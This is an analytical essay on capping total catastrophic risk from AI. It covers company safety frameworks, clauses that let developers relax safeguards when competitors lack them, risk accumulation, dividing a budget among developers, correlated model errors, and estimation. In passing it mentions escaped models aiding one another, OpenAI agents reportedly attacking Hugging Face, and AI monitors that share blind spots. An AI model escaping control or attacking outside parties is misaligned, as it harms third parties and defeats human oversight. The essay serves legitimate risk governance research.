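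Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a stock market filing on 10 November 2026. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on its current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true. Assessing each model separately would have missed what the company concluded about itself.

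METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, thought it plausible that Anthropic's earlier models, those of mid-July, had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The threshold measures the speed of research at one company, which is only indirectly related to the expected harm to society.

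### Proposals for a numerical limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made an early case for stating how much risk is too much. For example, a developer might set a maximum number of percentage points by which an AI system may raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. The paper described such limits as more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because risk estimates are unreliable. It therefore recommended that companies use risk limits to choose their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those capability thresholds to make decisions.

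In that example, the limit is a per-unit target because it restricts the increase in risk from one system. Ten systems could each raise the likelihood of an attack by one percentage point and stay within a one-point limit, but together they might raise it by ten points.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose something closer to a budget. A developer would proceed roughly as follows:

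1. Set a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability of a given amount of harm per year.
2. Divide it among capabilities. A company that wants its models to be better at coding might allow more of the total for cyberattacks.
3. Use experts and models of how harm could happen to work out which safeguards each level of capability requires.
4. Stop development if the safeguards are not good enough.

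In their invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They acknowledge that linking test scores to risk in this way is still difficult.

It is less clear whether this budget covers all developers together or only one. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, and think regulators should ideally set it. Without regulation, they want each developer to set and publish its own. But if ten developers each adopt a limit of 1% a year and their risks are independent, the limits allow a total risk of almost 10% a year. Another of their examples is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that "an LLM" (a large language model) enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If that limit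 covers all models together, it is a total risk budget. If it applies to each model, and ten models are exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one such attack within a year would be 65%, again if the risks are independent.

The proposed developer records have the same ambiguity. For each risk, a company would record the remaining risk of its "riskiest model", not the total across all its models. That figure may be nearly right for the risk from an attacker who needs only one model and picks the best, but it is a poor measure of accident risk because accidents can happen to users of every model.

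They also cite the FAA's one-in-a-billion figure as an example of a limit set by a regulator, but an AI regulator that copied it would be setting a per-unit target.

### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it must decide in advance how it will judge whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must define measurable risk tiers and allow a safety margin, and it must not proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

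The company chooses the tiers, which must refer to a model's capabilities and may also include estimates of risk. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the public summary of the company's compliance with the Code, sorts cyber capabilities into three tiers. The highest includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

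The current policies and the proposals therefore differ in whose risk they cover and in whether they give a probability:

| Policy or proposal | Whose risk | Harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons thresholds | One model's | Catastrophic | None |
| OpenAI | One model's | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | No maximum |
| EU Code | One model's | Developer defines tiers | Optional |
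| Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung | The increase from one system | A stated amount | A stated number of percentage points |
| Campos and colleagues | Society's in principle, one developer's for now | For example, $500 million | For example, 1% a year |

### Comparing a model with its competitors

A developer can estimate a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline, instead of its whole risk. This is usually easier, but the result depends on the baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline in one of its tiers for biological and chemical weapons, and Anthropic suggests the best models of 2023 as a baseline for new kinds of weapons. Those baselines are fixed, but one that includes competitors' current models changes whenever a competitor releases a new model.

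Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies referred to this second kind of baseline, explicitly or implicitly, as of October 2025:

| Company | What its framework allowed or considered |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lowering safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Adjusting safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones |
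| Google DeepMind | Adjusting security if similar, publicly available models have weaker security |
| Meta | Whether a threat could be carried out without this particular model |
| Microsoft | What a model adds to other available tools, including openly downloadable models |
| Amazon | What a model adds to publicly available research and tools |

Taken literally, Meta's test gives a strange result when two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day. An attacker could use either, so neither model "uniquely" enables the attack and neither is critical. The GovAI researchers describe a similar problem with asbestos, in which a worker is exposed at five mines and exposure at any two is enough to make him ill. Each mine's owner can argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

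The Anthropic and OpenAI clauses are the most explicit. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards in such a case because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to reduce that risk to acceptable levels.

OpenAI's clause, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, has more conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that the other developer has released such a system, and judge that a change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim. But if the other developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI's could be weak and still be more protective.

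### The companies' case

The argument for these clauses is strongest for deliberate misuse. Suppose a competitor has released a model that anyone can download and that gives good advice on making a biological weapon. A terrorist refused by a careful company's model can use the competitor's instead. The careful company's filters then prevent few or no attacks, but still block legitimate questions from biologists.

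Anthropic argues more broadly that if one developer paused to build better protections while others went ahead without them, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This could make the world more dangerous. In Anthropic's view, the risk that matters to society is the combined risk from all developers.

The same reasoning supports a total risk budget, and it seems right as far as it goes. A rule achieves little if it makes one company's models safer without lowering total risk. But the clauses don't limit total risk. A company applying one of them considers how much risk it would add, and could reach the same decision whether the existing risk was tolerable or far too high. The more dangerous its competitors' models are, the smaller its own addition looks.

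### Three difficult judgements

To use such a clause properly, a company must establish that another model has crossed a capability threshold, that the model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that weakening the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. If the company had an independent 80% chance of being right about each of these, it would be right about all three only about half the time.

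Companies find the first judgement hard even for their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards while it was still working out whether the model needed them. To judge a competitor's model, Anthropic might have to rely on published test results that are incomplete or exaggerated. The second judgement is no easier, because companies keep some safeguards secret and have no agreed way to measure how well safeguards work. Commercial pressure pushes both judgements towards the conclusion that a company can relax.

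The third judgement depends on how people use the models. Would-be attackers may not know which model is the most dangerous, or may not manage to run it. Suppose there are 100 would-be attackers. Eighty use a competitor's unprotected model, which gives each a 1% chance of success. The other 20 use the developer's own model, which they already know and whose safeguards limit each attacker's chance to 0.1%. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.82. If the developer removes its safeguards to match the competitor, the number rises to 1, an increase of 22%. Two unprotected models with different strengths may also be more useful to an attacker together than either is alone.

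For accidents, such as bad medical advice, the companies' argument is much weaker because the harm grows with exposure. Suppose a competitor's model has 10 million users and seriously harms one in a million each year, while a more careful company's model has 90 million users and seriously harms one in 10 million. Together, the two models seriously harm 19 people a year. If the careful company adopts the competitor's standards, the total rises to 100, even though its model is no worse than one already on the market.

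Williams and colleagues expect the argument to fail most clearly for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down a model. If one risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second could double that chance, and models that escaped might help one another.

### How small increases accumulate

Even if every judgement is correct, a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose each company considers an increase of 5% over the current total risk too small to matter. After the first release, the total is 1.05 times its original level, and this higher figure becomes the baseline for the second. After ten releases it is

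1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times the original level, an increase of 63%. No company has broken its rule or added more than 5%. If six companies each released four such models a year, the total would more than triple within the year.

The choice of baseline makes a large difference:

| Rule | After 1 release | After 10 releases | After 24 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each release may add 5% of the current total | +5% | +63% | +223% |
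| Each release may add 5% of the original total | +5% | +50% | +120% |
| All releases together may add 5% of the original total | +5% | +5% | +5% |

Fixing the baseline slows the growth of total risk but doesn't stop it. Only the third rule keeps total risk within a limit, and it requires someone to keep a running sum of all the risk added since the start.

The GovAI researchers call this accumulation a "boiling frog" effect because it can be gradual enough to go unnoticed. They also describe a faster route to the same outcome, in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid falling behind.

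Total risk would stay almost level if hospitals, software companies and governments improved their defences enough to cut the risk by 5% between releases. New models can help, for instance by finding security flaws for defenders to fix. But a company that looks only at its own 5% won't know whether defences are improving fast enough.

### How the clauses have changed

Anthropic's clause has become broader over time. In 2023 the company reserved the option of loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. In October 2024 it replaced this with the more general clause about competitors. Its main promise at the time was still about its own models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable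 levels".

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and stopped promising to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development and turned some demanding measures into recommendations for the industry. One of these is Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting models from theft. Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place.

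Anthropic's old policy was to apply its full safeguards unless a competitor's failure gave it a reason to relax them. It now follows its own plan and commits to the stricter industry-wide standard only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while others race ahead, had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

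Anthropic also made a promise that works in the opposite direction from a marginal risk clause. It will match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. One company's improvement could then spread to another, at least where safeguards are inexpensive.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of certain measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that line in September 2025 but kept the option of adjusting security in light of competitors' models. It still says that some measures protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

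OpenAI's clause may change too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. In the breach, a month earlier, OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

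## How would a risk budget divide among AI models and developers?

A regulator with a total risk budget for AI could divide it by developer, by model or by amount of use. Dividing by use suits accidents best, because accidents become more frequent as people use AI more. But some AI risks are not the sum of separate shares. A terrorist may need only one badly protected model, and a flaw common to many models can make them all fail at once.

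Two existing proposals divide risk within one company or one system. Campos and colleagues propose that a company split its risk tolerance among capabilities such as coding. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) split a single AI system's budget among its training data, hardware and models. Software monitors the system's behavior and estimates how much of each part of the budget it is using. They mention that further parts could cover interactions among several AI systems, but leave these out as a first approximation.

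Neither proposal specifies how large one developer's share should be when other developers draw on the same total. Ziosi and colleagues list a closely related open problem: how to measure AI risk so that a build-up across the whole field can be detected.

### What should count as one unit?

Banerjee and Raju point out that a model has no fixed risk of its own, because the risk also depends on how people deploy it. Suppose a company sells the same three models for two years. Its users increase from 50 million to 200 million, and the average user's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) work three times as many hours. Total hours of agent work grow twelvefold, so if the accident rate per hour stays the same, there will be twelve times as many accidents. A developer that estimated each model's yearly risk only at release would miss this increase.

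Every other unit has weaknesses too:

| Unit | How a developer could game it | How growth could outrun it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Sell one model as several, each with its own limit | Each model gains users |
| Developer-year | Split into several companies | Each company does more |
| Training run | Extend an old run instead of starting a new one | Each run yields more versions of a model |
| User | Register extra accounts to claim a larger share | Each user runs more agents |
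| Hour of agent work | Run agents slowly or on pointless tasks to claim a larger share | Agents do more in an hour |

Even counting models is difficult. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that one public leaderboard hosted over 2,000 of them in 2025, and many are closely related. For example, two of Meta's models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong, which fits with one being built on the other. If each model had its own risk limit, Meta would get two allowances for nearly the same model.

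Counting developers has a similar problem. Ziosi and colleagues note that the line between a system's producer and its user blurs when customers train a model further and use it in their own products. If a bank retrains a model and runs it on its own computers, the bank and the original developer could each argue that the risk should count against the other's budget.

A risk budget based on the number of users would leave out the agents that a developer runs for itself, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Training runs are a better unit for dangers that arise before release, but counting them doesn't measure how widely people later use each model.

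Hours of agent work are the closest equivalent to aviation's flight hours, but the risk in an hour of agent work can change. If agents become five times faster, they can take five times as many risky actions in an hour. An hour spent drafting emails is also much less dangerous than an hour controlling a power grid. For accidents, the best unit is probably an action in a system where a mistake could do serious harm. Someone would have to decide which systems qualify, much as the European rules set a threshold for each hazardous substance.

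### A worked example with thirteen developers

Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with a safety framework. The other figures here are invented. Suppose each organisation runs three models, and a government limits the chance that AI causes an accident killing more than 1,000 people to 1 in 1,000 a year. Equal shares would give each developer a limit of 1 in 13,000 a year and each of the 39 models a limit of 1 in 39,000 a year.

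Suppose also that all AI agents together work 10 billion hours a year, divided equally among the developers. The ceiling then permits one such accident in 10 trillion hours. Three changes show how the rules differ:

| Case | Equal shares: yearly limit for each developer | Equal shares: hours permitted per accident | Shares by use: yearly limit for each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 13,000 | 10 trillion | 1 in 13,000 |
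| Thirteen newcomers take a tenth of the use | 1 in 26,000 | 18 trillion for the old developers, 2 trillion for the new | 1 in 14,400 for the old, 1 in 130,000 for the new |
| Total use doubles | 1 in 13,000 | 20 trillion | 1 in 13,000 |
| One developer has half the use | 1 in 13,000 | 65 trillion for the largest, 5.4 trillion for the others | 1 in 2,000 for the largest, 1 in 24,000 for the others |

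When the number of developers doubles, equal shares halve each developer's limit, and the limit for each model falls to 1 in 78,000 a year. The original developers then have to become almost twice as safe per hour, even though the newcomers together do only a tenth of the work. Dividing the budget by use lowers the original developers' limits much less, but gives each newcomer a limit of only 1 in 130,000. If the government instead kept the old limit of 1 in 13,000 for each of the 26 developers, the total risk could reach 1 in 500.

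When use doubles, the yearly limits stay the same under either rule, so every developer's permitted accident rate per hour halves. If the actual rate per hour doesn't fall, the total risk again reaches 1 in 500, even with no new companies or models. Developers would have to recalculate their permitted rate as use grows, just as air traffic planners had to update their targets with new forecasts.

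Equal shares are hardest to justify in the last case, where the developer with half the market has to be twelve times safer per hour than each of its competitors. That would strongly discourage it from growing, and if customers moved to the less careful companies, the average hour of AI use could become more dangerous. If shares are proportional to use, every developer has to meet the same standard of one accident in 10 trillion hours, but the largest developer holds half the budget. If its three models split that half equally, each is allowed a risk of 1 in 6,000 a year.

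### Accidents and loss of control

Adding up the shares works reasonably well for accidents in ordinary use, because one company's bad medical advice doesn't prevent another's. For these accidents, the suitable limit is a total, with each company's share based on use.

Williams and colleagues think that structural risks, which come from how AI changes institutions and incentives, may also grow as more risky models come into use. For example, officials might lose the ability to do their work without AI. Adding up the risk from each model is less suitable here because no single model causes the change, so there is no obvious way to assign the harm to a developer. The thousandth office to depend on AI may also add more risk than the first, if offices that can still work without AI could help the others in an emergency.

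Each developer's systems are a separate opportunity for loss of control, so while the chances are small, the total risk is close to the sum of each developer's risk. That sum has to include the risk from models in training and from agents that developers use internally. It understates the total risk if escaped models help one another, for example by exchanging code.

### Misuse and the weakest model

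Adding up each developer's risk can overstate the total risk of misuse. Suppose twelve of the thirteen developers protect their models so well that each developer's models, if they were the only ones available, would have a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of enabling a catastrophic attack. The thirteenth developer has no safeguards, and the chance for its models is 1 in 1,000. The thirteen chances add up to 1.12 in 1,000. But if every attacker finds and uses the unprotected models, the true total is 1 in 1,000, and withdrawing the other twelve developers' models would not reduce it.

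If the thirteenth developer instead meets the same standard as the others, the total risk falls by at least 87%, to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 7,700, depending on whether the attackers would all have tried the same model or different ones. The limit should therefore be a minimum standard for every model capable enough to help with an attack. Shares of a budget work badly here because, if developers could trade them, the careless company might buy the careful ones' unused allowances and keep its models unprotected.

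This assumes that attackers can find the weakest model and switch to it easily. If some attackers stay with the model they know, well-protected models also add risk, and the total moves back towards the sum.

A minimum standard is also a per-unit target, so total risk can grow with the number of attempts even if the standard is met. If safeguards stop 999 in 1,000 serious attempts and there are 100 attempts a year, one should succeed every ten years on average. With 1,000 attempts a year, one should succeed every year on average. The standard would have to become stricter if cheaper or more capable AI attracted more attackers.

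### Models used together

An attacker can also split a task among several models. A well-protected model might answer harmless-looking technical questions, and a weaker, unprotected one might then assemble the answers into a plan.

The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of models, as it does for aircraft in shared airspace. The 39 models in the example make 741 pairs, and 78 models would make 3,003. If every pair added a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, the pairs would use up 7% of the ceiling with 39 models and 30% with 78. Most pairs probably add nothing, because the two models are good at the same things, but a few might add a great deal.

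No single developer can keep the risk from combinations of models within its own share of the budget, because that risk depends on what other companies have released. The minimum standard is a better place to address it, if the standard requires developers to test each new model alongside the most capable models already available. The regulator could also set aside part of the budget for combinations that nobody thought to test.

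### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

If several companies use the same training data, methods or suppliers, their models may fail at the same time. Researchers have measured how often models make the same errors on test questions and programming tasks, where errors are common enough to count. They generally find that models share errors much more often than they would if they failed independently, but researchers disagree about what this means.

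Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

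Part of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Students who had never spoken to each other would also agree more than a third of the time.

AI models also tend to make similar errors on forecasting questions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the result. According to earlier research that Spiro cites, human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

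However, Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, so both models' errors include the same outcome. If two forecasters knew nothing and always answered 50%, their errors would have a correlation of 1. Some of the 0.77 therefore comes from this method and would appear even if the models had no flaw in common.

Programming experiments give a more direct test, because they compare how often programs fail together with how often they would if their failures were independent. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs failed together more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs. Two or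 more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the programming language or the company didn't prevent this. The most common mistake, made by many agents, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

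Using several programs still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three and used each group's majority answer. The average number of failures dropped from 387 to 131, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. Voting can remove a mistake only if just one of the three programs makes it.

A study with a larger set of tasks found a less favourable result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave twelve models 224 programming problems and discarded solutions that failed basic tests. A single remaining program solved its problem completely 88% of the time. Having five programs vote raised this to 91%, but that gain was only 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved just 24% of the possible gain.

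The two studies that compare strong and weak models measured different things. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed on more distinctive sets of tests. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because two models can fail the same question with different wrong answers. Neither finding is a good basis for predicting whether future models will become more alike.

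### Hard questions or shared flaws?

Models may also fail together simply because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same kind of leaderboard data with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Most of the excess correlations between AI models then became much smaller, and some turned slightly negative.

But they could identify hard questions only by seeing which ones the models got wrong. If every model in the data had the same blind spot, the questions that exposed it would look hard, and the correlation would disappear from the results. This happened when Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone. The models seemed almost uncorrelated until the researchers added other companies' models for comparison. The low correlation in the full data could therefore mean either that the models fail independently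 or that models across the industry share weaknesses.

Every model may fail in the same rare situation, either because the situation is too difficult or because their training gave them the same flaw. The cause hardly affects the size of the joint failure, but it matters a great deal for the remedy. Using models from different companies can help with a shared flaw in training, but it won't help if the task is too hard for all of them.

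None of these experiments measures catastrophes, and a model that chooses the wrong answer in an exam won't necessarily fail dangerously in use. But they do show that a budget shouldn't treat different brands of AI as independent without evidence. Shared weaknesses also affect the risk estimates for single models, because developers can use one AI system to check another. Suppose two monitors each miss 1 in 100 dangerous actions. If they fail independently, both miss the same action 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a weakness they share, both miss it about 1 time in 900. A developer that claimed to meet its limit of 1 in 39,000 by assuming independence could be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

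Kim and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they used one model to grade another's answers. The grader tended to overrate less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones.

### Capping one shared cause

A limit on expected harm doesn't limit how much harm can happen at once, so harm from a shared cause needs its own cap. According to *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), many industries depend on the same AI components, particularly access to a few companies' models, so one failure could cascade across them. The paper warns that insurers will find the combined risk hard to evaluate. An insurer can limit how much it covers against any single cause, and a regulator could do something similar.

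For example, suppose 400 hospitals use AI agents to allocate ambulances, and each agent has a hidden fault that will disable it once in 1,000 years on average. The expected number of hospitals affected is 0.4 a year, however many models they use. If all 400 use one model, the fault disables all their agents in the same hour. If no model may serve more than 100 hospitals and the four models have nothing important in common, the worst likely failure affects only 100 hospitals, and the others can help. However, these failures are four times as frequent.

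The cap works only if the regulator knows what the models have in common. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a model from Google and one from a smaller company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two. A hospital that used one as a backup for the other might have gained almost nothing. Ziosi and colleagues report proposals for an AI "bill of materials", a list of the components in a product, but there is no standard way to draw one up. A cap might also have to cover cloud providers, training data and AI systems that check other models, since any of these can cause several models to fail together.

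Spreading work across several models can cause more accidents when some are much safer than others, for example if 300 hospitals move from an excellent model to three mediocre ones. The case for a cap is therefore strongest where simultaneous failures would do much more harm than the same number of separate failures.

### Released weights are a lasting risk

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. A developer can switch off a model that customers reach only through the developer's own service, but it can't recall copies of weights that it has released for download or that a thief has stolen and shared.

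The risks from released models therefore add up from year to year within a yearly budget. Suppose developers release the weights of three models a year, and each adds a risk of 1 in 39,000 a year for as long as people can use it. After ten years, the 30 released models would together carry a risk of 1 in 1,300 a year, which is 77% of the ceiling. Less than a quarter of the budget would be left for all the developers' other models, even if they had improved their safeguards every year.

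To account for this, a regulator could count all of a model's expected future risk against the ceiling when it is released, much as the Nordic limit on collective radiation doses counted future doses. If the risk from a released model falls by 20% a year, as defences improve and people move on to other models, its total future risk is five times its first-year risk. Three releases a year would then use 15 of the 39 model shares, or 38% of the ceiling, and the combined yearly risk from all past releases would never exceed that amount.

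The risk may not decline so steadily, because people can strip out a released model's safeguards with further training or give it better tools than its developer had when testing it. If the risk stays constant forever, the total future charge is infinite, and no release fits within the budget. A regulator would have to choose a time horizon, and that choice could affect the result more than anything measured in the model.

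For misuse, adding up the risks of all past releases overstates the danger, because an attacker has little reason to use an old model when a more capable one is available. A new release weaker than the best one already available adds almost no risk. A more capable release sets a minimum level of risk that other developers' safeguards can't reduce. The suitable limit combines a standard that a model must meet before its weights become public with a cap on the risk from everything already released.

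### One ceiling in several parts

These differences suggest dividing the ceiling by type of risk before dividing anything among developers. An invented split of the 1 in 1,000, widened to cover every kind of AI catastrophe, might look like this:

| Type of risk | Part of the ceiling, per year | Form of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and loss of control | 1 in 2,500 | A sum, with a share for each developer based on use, including its own |
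| Misuse of models that developers still control | 1 in 4,000 | A minimum standard for every capable model |
| Models used together | 1 in 20,000 | The same standard, with joint tests |
| Failures from a shared cause | 1 in 5,000 | A cap on dependence on any one cause |
| Released or stolen weights | 1 in 10,000 | A standard before release and a cap on the accumulated risk |

The regulator would divide only the first part among developers. Thirteen developers of equal size would each have a limit of 1 in 32,500 a year instead of 1 in 13,000, and a developer with half the use would have a limit of 1 in 5,000. For the other parts, the regulator would have to derive a standard or cap from the permitted total, using estimates of how many attackers there are or how much of the economy depends on one model. If those estimates are wrong, the total could exceed 1 in 1,000 even if every developer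 met its obligations.

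## Who could set, measure and enforce a total for AI?

A government that wanted to cap the total risk from AI would have to choose a ceiling, estimate how much of the allowed risk each developer was using, and deal with developers in other countries. The estimate is the hardest of these tasks.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Experts disagree widely about catastrophic AI risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports on a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The median answer was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively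 zero.

A panel can give a much narrower range without knowing any more. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds and let them see each other's reasoning between rounds. The panel's average estimate was a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody added new safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The 95% interval was only 16.9% to 26.4%, but it describes the panel's average belief. Saeri and colleagues warn that such figures are not calibrated frequencies.

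If the panel were right, the yearly risk from this source alone would be about 4.7%. That is 47 times the ceiling of 1 in 1,000 in the earlier example with thirteen developers, so there would be no risk allowance left to divide among them. The comparison is loose because the panel also counted purely financial disasters. A regulator also can't add up the panel's 24 types of risk, because they overlap. The experts gave each type a chance of more than 5% even with practical safeguards. If the types were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be over 70%, but an AI-assisted biological weapon, for instance, fits in two of them.

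AI models' answers vary less than the researchers' do. Kauk put the survey question to 241 models, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, including published surveys, which would weaken the case for a regulator to rely on this narrower range.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to improve AI risk modeling. The paper takes the 1975 reactor study as an inspiration, but Rasmussen's team could list most of the ways a reactor might fail, and nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system. Analysts therefore model a few scenarios, and the result may be only a lower bound on the total risk. If those scenarios contain a fifth of the true risk, and their estimated risk equals a budget of 1 in 1,000 a year, the true risk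 is 1 in 200 a year, five times the budget.

Most of these models also treat the steps in a scenario as independent. Suppose an attack has five steps, and one attacker in ten could manage each step with an AI model's help. If attackers who manage one step are no more or less likely to manage the others, 1 in 100,000 completes the attack, but if the same attackers manage every step, 1 in 10 does. The workshop participants thought the assumption of independence was rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

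The record of catastrophes also can't be used to correct such errors in time. Even if the true risk were 1 in 100 a year, ten times the ceiling, there would be a 37% chance of a century without a catastrophe.

Some parts of a risk estimate can rest on better evidence than the whole. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) starts with the risk from attacks that make little or no use of AI, for which there are case studies and threat reports. Nine experts then estimated how much AI would change factors such as the chance that an attack succeeds, giving a range for each. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking such estimates against trials that measure how much a model helps novice hackers. Such trials can correct the estimate for a single factor, but not the final probability of a disaster.

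### What a factor of 100 does to the shares

Suppose the true risk from each developer could be ten times higher or lower than the estimate. In the earlier example, thirteen equal developers each had a limit of 1 in 13,000 a year. If every estimate is exactly at the limit and all are wrong in the same direction, the total risk could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 a year.

The middle of the range is not a safe choice either, because a tenfold underestimate hides much more risk than a tenfold overestimate invents. If the range covers the middle 90% of possibilities, and errors up and down are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the average risk is about 2.7 times the central estimate. The regulator therefore has to decide which figure must stay within the developer's share:

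| Figure that must stay below 1 in 13,000 a year | Highest central estimate the regulator can accept |
|---|---|
| The central estimate | 1 in 13,000 |
| The average over the range | 1 in 35,000 |
| The top of the range | 1 in 130,000 |

A developer with a central estimate of 1 in 50,000 passes the first two tests and fails the third, although its safeguards are the same in each case.

The best reply is that a rough budget can still rank developers and restrict the worst. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models may give different estimates of the expected damage but the same answer about which safeguard would help most. They think such agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy.

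A regulator can rank developers more reliably when its risk estimates share the same errors. Suppose one developer is three times as dangerous as another. If both estimates have errors as large as those above, and the errors are independent, the regulator ranks the two in the wrong order 29% of the time. Using the same risk model for both, as the Dutch authorities did for industrial plants, cancels much of the error. If the remaining error is a factor of two in either direction, the ranking is wrong 3% of the time.

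A regulator could therefore use a budget to decide who should reduce risk first, or to stop a project far more dangerous than the rest, but not to certify that the total was below 1 in 1,000. Koessler and colleagues similarly advise that risk limits should inform decisions about AI but not determine them.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that a developer should publish an estimate of the total risk it causes, including risks that nobody has thought of, even if the number is a guess. Other people could then criticise it. This seems right, and it doesn't require an estimate accurate enough to divide.

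### Would a budget entitle companies to impose risk?

A company's share of a risk budget can look like a permit to endanger people who never agreed to the risk. If companies treat their shares as entitlements, the total risk will also tend to rise to the limit.

The usual reply is to combine the limit with a duty to reduce risk below it. In British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. AI developers could have the same duty. If twelve of the thirteen developers could reasonably reduce their risk to a tenth of their shares, and the thirteenth used its whole share, the total would be 17% of the ceiling.

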